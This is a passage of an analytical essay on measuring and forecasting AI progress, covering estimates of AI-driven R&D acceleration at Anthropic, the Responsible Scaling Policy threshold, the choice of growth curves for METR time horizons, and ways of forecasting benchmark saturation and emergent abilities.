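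If the trend line is split at Opus 4.6, the slope after the split depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and one model isn't enough to distinguish a faster pace from a one-off jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview result, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than Anthropic's own trend would predict. Leaked information described Mythos as the start of a new tier of models, larger than Opus. If the extra size caused the gain, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the score.

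Opus 4.7 came out soon after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error. It didn't affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic's frontier filter includes only models that outscore every earlier model, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

This rule makes sense for measuring a company's best model, but when it is used to detect acceleration, an ordinary result straight after a record can't lower the estimate. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 counted equally, their average would be 3.4 points above the old line, and the rough ratios would fall from 2.1 and 3.6 to about 1.7 and 2.5. But if Opus 4.7 is a smaller, cheaper model, its score is weak evidence of the best model Anthropic could build at the time, which is a reason not to average them. A separate trend for each tier would avoid mixing the two, but the Mythos tier had only one model then,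 and a trend needs at least two.

### Later estimates

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

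The next estimates came from system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Mowshowitz reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for a Claude Haiku model.

For 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, METR staff examined research at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and seeing scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It judged this range from all the evidence, including much that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

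The AECI estimate is narrower in scope. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. These choices therefore affected the estimate more than sampling error did, especially at the lower end, where 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

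The table shows what the main estimates imply. The last column gives the time needed for an amount of progress that used to take two years, if the new pace continues.

| Estimate | Pace relative to before | Time for two years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 13 months |
| Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | 6 months |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | at most 16 months |
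| Haiku system card | about 1.7 | 14 months |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 13 months |
| METR, lowest and highest alternatives | 1.1 and 2.9 | 22 and 8 months |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |

The first two estimates lacked data from the models released after Mythos Preview. That data has not supported the ratio of 4.28. The ratio of 1.86, which came from spreading the gain over a longer period, is almost the same as METR's later estimate, but the methods and models differ enough that the match may be partly luck.

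Unreleased models matter to METR's result. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be consistent with progress jumping at Mythos and otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Internal models can also distort a comparison if the analyst treats them differently in the two periods. A developer usually has a model for some time before releasing it. Suppose models are completed three months before release, and the analyst dates them by release before the break but by completion after it. Even if progress were steady, the first twelve months after the break would show 15 months' worth of gains, and the pace would seem to have risen by 25%. To rule this out, the analyst has to use the same dating rule throughout and include internal models from the earlier period.

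### The policy threshold and the baseline

These ratios matter because Anthropic has tied a commitment to a similar number. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) describes two conditions for meeting it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

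In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

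The threshold is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier period as much as on the recent one. Accounts of METR's finding describe the earlier period differently. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Cotra compares the year from October 2025 with the 12 months before it. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) refers to the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz give the dates as March 2024 to October 2025. That is 19 months, so Linch's description is close, while Cotra's leaves out the first seven.

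The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, while METR's ratio uses the slope over a fixed period of 19 months. The two are the same if Anthropic's scores rose at a constant rate throughout. But if Anthropic's best sustained stretch was, for example, 15% faster than its average for the period, the AECI ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.65, well below the threshold. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

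The policy would also have to specify how long a "sustained" rate must last. If three months were enough, a single strong model could produce a very fast baseline and make the threshold much harder to reach. A rate measured over several years would be steadier but would include more of the period before the industry sped up in 2024. A 12-month minimum seems a reasonable compromise because it would usually include several releases.

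Estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 would give different answers to whether Anthropic has doubled its pace, even though the evidence can't distinguish between them. A company that wants the threshold to work as a warning should therefore act when the upper part of the range reaches two, rather than when the central estimate does. On METR's figures, the upper part has already reached two. The wording Cotra describes allows this approach, because Anthropic can meet the first condition by either expecting or observing a doubling.

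### The case that the acceleration is real

There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since late 2025. Every version of METR's AECI analysis gave a ratio above one, and the acceleration has continued across several models since Mythos Preview. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest explanation, did not cause the jump. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

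The result also surprised people who seemed well placed to predict it. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team did not expect a substantial one. This makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress, and moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that one would arrive before 2029.

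Cotra asked how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. Their ideas improve only the efficiency of training, and growth in compute supplies the rest, so efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, the required speed-up in labour is the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate was about ten times.

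Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The match with the calculation is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra stresses that much higher or lower values are plausible. The same calculation gives anyone who doubts a tenfold speed-up in research labour a reason to doubt that AI has doubled overall progress.

### The case for caution

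Some of the apparent change in pace may still be a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the points in METR's chart and accepted that a jump alone didn't explain them. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Delaying the change in slope by ten weeks, to give the new model time to affect research, raised the ratio to 1.69. A forecaster who accepts either fit would still expect fast progress, but at clearly less than twice the old pace.

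dprkay also found that the two families of models can't both stay on their recent trends. Without the Mythos models, scores rose by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos, so Opus would soon overtake the larger models. One possible explanation is that Anthropic used Mythos to help train the smaller models, which let them catch up. This is the same distinction between catch-up growth and growth at the frontier that appeared in the compute data, and a trend that combines the families can't separate the two.

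Another explanation is that Anthropic sped up late for the same reason OpenAI had sped up earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no break then, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025, when the slope roughly doubled, with a fairly straight line on either side. Few people attributed OpenAI's break to AI agents helping with research, because agents weren't yet good enough. If Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later, its break doesn't need a new explanation.

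This account fits METR's result for the whole industry. With models from every developer included, the ratio is 1.4, much lower than for Anthropic alone, perhaps because the earlier period already contained OpenAI's faster growth. METR offers two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The main weakness of nostalgebraist's account is the timing. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, but the effect did not appear until autumn. Anthropic may have expanded this kind of training gradually, which would explain the delay.

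METR's view is partly compatible with this. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what sustains the faster pace now. This matters because the policy threshold's second condition concerns the cause, but outsiders can't examine METR's main evidence on that question.

The scores may also overstate what the models can do outside the benchmarks. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the link between well-specified tasks and broader abilities is uncertain. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon is a reason not to assume that a doubling in the AECI means a doubling in useful research, though it can't show how quickly Anthropic is improving.

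New models should help separate these explanations. If Anthropic made a single late switch to a better training method, its scores should keep rising along roughly the present line or flatten. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects the line has already steepened, from about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 to about twice the old pace more recently, but acknowledges the pattern could be noise.

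## Choosing the shape of the curve

A straight line through Anthropic's past scores will predict too little progress if the trend keeps getting steeper, and too much if it flattens. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and argued that growth could soon level off. Nine months later, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

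Curves like these can fit the same past data because they differ little at first. An S-curve grows almost exponentially, then slows as it nears a ceiling. Three doubling times before its inflection point, it is 11% below the matching exponential. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential, and three doubling times later it is a ninth as high. METR (2026) said in a January note that its error bars are usually about a factor of two in each direction. The slowdown therefore couldn't be detected from one model's horizon until the S-curve was halfway to its ceiling. It could be detected sooner from a series of models, unless their errors were similar.

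### Five shapes and their possible causes

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth on METR's chart is purely an observation. Anyone who extends it needs a reason to think it will continue.

**Exponential growth** has a constant doubling time *d*:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

The horizon could grow exponentially if inputs such as compute grow by the same factor every year and each doubling of inputs lengthens the horizon by the same proportion. Falling error rates could also cause exponential growth. Suppose a task consists of many equally hard steps, and a model has a small chance *q* of failing at each one, with no way to recover. Its 50% horizon is then about 0.69/*q* steps. If developers halve *q* every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months, even though accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%. This is a simplification, because real agents often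 fix their mistakes.

**Piecewise growth** is exponential on both sides of a breakpoint τ, with a different doubling time on each side:

log h(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

It suits a one-off change, such as the introduction of reasoning models, that moves progress to a new steady pace.

**Superexponential growth** has a doubling time that shrinks as it proceeds. A simple version adds a squared term, with *c* above zero:

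log h(t) = a + b × t + c × t²

The usual explanation for a faster-than-exponential curve is feedback, in which AI does a growing share of AI research. Spending that rises at an ever faster rate could also produce one.

**Hyperbolic growth** is an extreme kind of superexponential growth that reaches infinity on a particular date, t₀:

h(t) = m / (t₀ − t)

Hyperbolic growth needs very strong feedback, with growth proportional to the square of the current level. A forecaster can also get a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date by assuming that each doubling takes, for example, 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. In the error-rate example, growth is hyperbolic if the error rate falls by the same amount each month until it reaches zero.

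**S-shaped growth** has a ceiling, γ. The most common version is the logistic curve:

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−s(t − t₀)))

The inflection point is t₀, and *s* sets how quickly the curve rises. This shape suits a technology whose easy improvements run out. The error-rate example produces exactly this curve if one part of the error keeps halving while another part never goes away. Percentage scores also have a ceiling, but only because they can't exceed 100%.

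### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which curve shapes best predicted data they had not yet been fitted to. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2 results.

Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways. The first kept only models that beat every earlier model, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The last two used daily values. The third carried the best score forward until a new record, and the fourth drew a straight line between records, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

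Epoch then fitted eight curves to each version. In the table, *y* is the index score or the logarithm of the time horizon, and *t* is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula for *y* | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a breakpoint | May change once |
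| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For time horizons, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, so the "global linear" curve means the horizon grows exponentially. The curve labelled "exponential" means the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

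To compare the curves, Epoch ran a backtest with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to early data, measured the error in its predictions of later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons and in January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured errors for the next observation alone and for periods of three, six, nine and 12 months. It decided in advance to use the six-month period as its main test, so that it could not choose a period after seeing which curve each one favoured.

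Epoch also checked whether the rankings depended on a few data points. It left out each observation in turn or, with daily data, each continuous block covering 10% of the points. If a curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch counted it among the best-performing fits. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 under all four ways of preparing the data. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best across those three measures, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving roughly two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

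On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break in the trend.

This is better evidence of acceleration than a visible bend in a chart, but the backtest probably overstates the advantage of the reasoning split. Epoch chose its candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in January 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first one, o1-preview, until September. A six-month test also can't show which shape will hold for five years. Mathematics and programming dominate the three measures that sped up,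 and progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

### Four trajectories that fit METR's data

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested how far the choice of shape affects long-range forecasts. The Bayesian model behind Moss's 80% horizons estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together. Moss ran it with four trends in ability. With a linear trend, horizons grow exponentially, and with a quadratic trend they grow faster than that. With a power law, growth can be slower or faster than exponential. The saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

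The four versions fitted almost equally well. Their scores on a leave-one-out measure of predictive accuracy differed by about six points at most, which Moss considered too little to tell them apart. The table gives the average date each version predicts for reaching two 50% horizons, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true date with 95% probability if the model and its assumptions are right).

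| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept. 2028 (Mar. 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct. 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov. 2027 (Mar. 2027 to Oct. 2028) | Dec. 2029 (July 2028 to Mar. 2032) |
| Power law | Jan. 2028 (May 2027 to Jan. 2029) | June 2030 (Dec. 2028 to Jan. 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Switching from the linear to the quadratic trend makes the one-month horizon arrive ten months earlier and the 125-year horizon 31 months earlier. The saturating trend makes a much bigger difference, because it almost never reaches even one month. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, since the model treats human completion times as exact.

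Moss also tried a trend that becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from Moss's prior assumption, so the data provided almost no evidence about whether or when this would happen.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had used only the newer task suite and that some of the curves would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa guessed that the linear trend and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit best. But when Moss added the older data, the scores differed by only about three points. The older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well.

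Tomas Korenblit then fitted a trend with a breakpoint, which fell in early 2024. Bayesian stacking, a method that chooses model weights so that the combined predictions best match left-out data, gave this trend 64% of the weight and the linear one the rest. But the two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit said the result favored the breakpoint only slightly.

Leave-one-out scores may also be the wrong test for a forecast. They measure how well a trend predicts a missing result from a period the data already cover. All four trends can do that because they are nearly identical over that period.

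### A predicted plateau

The S-curve paper, dated 9 February 2026, used METR's results for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. Ge and colleagues first fitted a simple logistic curve and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original paper, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

Ge and colleagues then divided capability into two components:

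horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component covers improvements from larger models, better data and ordinary training. The reasoning component covers training to reason at length and is zero for models without such training. Each component follows its own S-curve over time. Because the components multiply, a new technology can keep overall growth going while an older one levels off. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Under this model, progress would soon plateau unless another breakthrough arrived.

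The paper evaluated its curves by their average squared error on the same data used to fit them. The error was 27 for the simple S-curve, 204 for the two-component S-curve, 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for a version of the two-component model with exponential components. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical misses are about 5, 14, 18 and 54 minutes, respectively.

These scores can't show which shape is right. Setting γ₂ close to zero turns the two-component exponential model into METR's curve, so the model should fit at least as well as METR's. Its score was more than eight times worse, apparently because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' passes and failures, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledge that these differences make the comparison unfair and that their models have more parameters than METR's.

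Measuring squared errors in minutes also gives the newest models almost all the influence on the fit. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds about 188 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating a three-second horizon by a factor of ten adds only 0.2. The simple S-curve therefore mainly reflects whether the last few horizons rose in a straight line when measured in minutes, and captures little of the overall growth since 2019.

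The paper's theoretical argument also does not account for the steepening of METR's trend after 2024. It proves that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially and then levels off. But in that simplified model, the growth rate falls throughout the middle phase as one technology after another reaches its limit. The fitted model can reproduce the steepening only because reasoning switches on for some AI models and not others.

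### The plateau and METR's later measurements

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. An inflection point in early June, between the two releases, implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data. The estimate was above the paper's ceiling of three and a half hours, but it was weak evidence against that ceiling because METR's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a later estimate of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which also includes the ceiling.

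Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of the model's interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Part of the gap comes from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about 5.5 hours, close to the lowest of METR's corrected estimates for Opus 4.6, so this one model does not decisively refute the ceiling.

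By November 2026, the evidence against a plateau was much stronger. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. Forty hours is about seven times the raised ceiling, though the exact multiple is uncertain because METR had changed its tasks again. METR's estimated doubling time was 3.6 months.

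The two-component forecast is harder to reject because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. A trend that doubled every seven months from GPT-5 would have reached just under seven hours by then. Both forecasts were therefore too low for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. After the June inflection point, the formula leaves less than one further doubling from reasoning, but going from seven hours to 40 takes two and a half doublings.

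Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough, so a defender could argue that one has since happened. But if any continued growth counts as evidence of a breakthrough, the prediction can never fail. To make it testable, its supporters would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough. The paper's stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and that argument doesn't depend on when progress slows.

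### Why a close fit can't locate a turning point

METR considers a logistic curve a poor choice for its data because there has been no sign of a slowdown. When only the early part of an S-curve is visible, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

Suppose an analyst measures three horizons, seven months apart, of one hour, two hours and about four hours. A logistic curve has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through all three points. If the third horizon is *H* hours, with *H* between two and four, the curve's ceiling is 4/(4 − H) hours. If *H* is above four, the same equation has no ceiling and becomes infinite on a finite date.

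| Third horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | Levels off at 5 hours |
| 3.5 hours | Levels off at 8 hours |
| 3.8 hours | Levels off at 20 hours |
| 4.0 hours | Doubles every seven months forever |
| 4.2 hours | Becomes infinite 19 months later |
| 4.4 hours | Becomes infinite 14 months later |

Each of these curves fits its data perfectly. The highest third measurement is only 38% above the lowest, well within METR's usual error bars. Using more models makes the fit more stable, but the curve's ceiling, or the date when it reaches infinity, still depends heavily on the latest models, whose horizons are the least certain.

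Superexponential fits deserve the same scepticism. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Later data favour some acceleration, but a single speed-up could be a one-off change or the start of continuing acceleration. A superexponential trend requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. METR's horizons don't clearly show this, since the November doubling time is shorter than some of the January estimates but not others.

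Superexponential forecasts have failed too. A commenter on tdo's post noted that AI 2027's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, reached only 25 minutes.

### What can justify a shape

When several curves fit the data, a causal mechanism can give analysts a reason to choose between them, but only if there is evidence of how strong the mechanism is. The feedback behind superexponential forecasts now has some support, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Analysts can also model the right mechanism and misjudge its strength. Lifland and colleagues had modelled AI speeding up AI research, but less than three months before November, the acceleration they later inferred from METR's report had under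 a 4% chance in even their most aggressive forecast.

For near-term events, the shape of the curve may matter less than the current pace. Lifland and colleagues' simplest extrapolation, which assumes no further acceleration, predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Their feedback model, restricted to scenarios that match the recent acceleration, has a median of February 2027. Part of that five-to-seven-month gap comes from a higher estimate of current ability rather than from feedback.

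Forecasts of inputs can show when a trend is likely to bend. If training compute grows fivefold a year and horizons double every seven months, each doubling of compute corresponds to about three quarters of a doubling in horizon. If compute growth slowed to one doubling a year and that relationship held, horizons would double every 16 months. Better algorithms could make horizons grow faster than this.

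Input forecasts can also be wrong about timing. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of compute, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026. In January the post put growth at tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months, and METR's November figure was the same. The prediction also covers 2027, however, so the slowdown could still come.

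Backtests are most convincing when they cover the same length of time as the forecast. Epoch's six-month test is useful for a forecast of next spring's models but provides little evidence about 2031. METR's data go back only to 2019, which is enough for about three separate two-year tests, and the earliest would have very few models to fit.

A forecaster who can't choose one curve can assign weights to several. Someone who gives Moss's linear trend half the weight and splits the rest between the quadratic and power-law trends gets an average date of about May 2031 for the 125-year horizon. But an average no longer makes sense if the saturating trend gets any weight, because that trend may never reach the target. The forecaster should then report the probability of reaching it by particular dates. Past accuracy can help set the weights, as in Korenblit's analysis, but for dates far beyond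 the data, the weights have to depend mostly on how plausible the mechanism behind each curve is.

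## Forecasting when a benchmark will be saturated

Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, whereas nobody knows whether time horizons have a ceiling. The forecaster still has to choose the exact ceiling for scores (100% or lower), how scores approach it, and what level counts as saturated.

### The ceiling and the transformation

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 60% in a year. When will it reach 90%?

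A straight line adds 20 points a year, so the remaining 30 points take 30/20 = 1.5 years. Half a year later, the line passes 100%, the highest possible score.

A logistic curve avoids this problem. The forecaster first transforms each score *s* into its ratio to the distance left below the ceiling *c*:

r = s / (c − s)

On a logistic curve, the ratio of the score to the gap between the score and the ceiling grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100%, a rise in the score from 40% to 60% over the past year takes the ratio from 40/60 = 0.67 to 60/40 = 1.5, a factor of 2.25. At a score of 90%, the ratio would be 90/10 = 9, six times its present value, so the score would reach 90% in ln(6)/ln(2.25) = 1.79/0.81 = 2.2 years.

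If 8% of the answer keys are wrong, the ceiling is 92%. The ratio then rises from 40/52 = 0.77 to 60/32 = 1.88, a factor of 2.44. A score of 90% is two points below the ceiling, so the ratio there is 90/2 = 45, 24 times its present value. Reaching 90% would therefore take ln(24)/ln(2.44) = 3.18/0.89 = 3.6 years.

All three curves pass exactly through both scores. How much they disagree depends on the target, as the waits in years show.

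| Target | Straight line | Logistic, 100% ceiling | Logistic, 92% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 3.1 | Never |

A forecaster who is free to choose the target should therefore pick one well below any plausible ceiling.

Many benchmarks also have a floor. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options. Subtracting this floor from the numerator of the ratio gives (s − 25)/(c − s), and the same two scores then represent faster progress. The forecast time to reach 90% falls from 2.2 years to 1.6 with a 100% ceiling, and from 3.6 years to 2.5 with a 92% ceiling.

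Wrong answer keys can put a benchmark's ceiling below 100%. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Although the gains shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5, the ratio of the score to the points remaining below a 93% ceiling rose from 13 to 21 to 32, growing by a factor of almost 1.6 each time. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but these don't show a slowdown in ability.

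The safest way to set the ceiling is to have experts check a sample of the questions, especially those that every strong model gets wrong. Estimating the ceiling from model scores works badly until the scores have levelled off.

### What counts as saturated

The simplest definition of saturation is a fixed score, such as 90% or 95%. This threshold is easy to check, but it may be above the highest score achievable on the benchmark. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the term loosely in this sense when it describes the model as saturating FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 98% and ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%.

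ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, shows why "human level" is a harder definition to apply. A model earns full marks if it completes every level in no more actions than the median person who completed that level. But many people don't complete every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. "Human level" could therefore mean a score of 48% or 100%.

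A third definition is that the benchmark no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into an index between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−(gap/noise)²)

The gap is the difference between the best score and the fifth best, and the noise is the standard error of that difference. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated.

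The index also involves judgment calls. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size. They therefore calculated the noise as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is high (0.84) when the test is treated as having 20 questions, but low (0.03) when all 400 are counted.

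When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for determining when one saturates.

The formula can also give a high value when every model fails. At launch, the four models on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, and the formula gives about 0.98 for those scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for scores near the ceiling. But they estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so the formula can give a high value in either case. A forecast of when a benchmark will stop separating models should therefore also require a minimum score.

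### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

A smooth curve is a poor forecasting tool if scores jump. In the early 2020s, researchers reported many "emergent abilities", which were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

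Their argument starts with tasks that give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each token right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting an answer of *L* tokens entirely right is

accuracy ≈ p^L

Suppose the error rate per token halves with each new model, and the answers are ten tokens long.

| Model | Chance per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
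|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| Second | 80% | 2 | 11% |
| Third | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| Fourth | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

A forecaster who saw only the first two accuracy scores would predict 21% for the third model with a straight line and 70% with a logistic curve. The third model's actual score is 35%, which a forecaster who tracked the number of wrong tokens would predict exactly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because the first model would more likely than not score zero on 100 questions.

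Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers. When they kept the strict rule but generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

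Later work found jumps that persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on the probability they gave to the correct choice. Performance on MMLU still began to rise sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, their results fell into two separate clusters even under a continuous measure.

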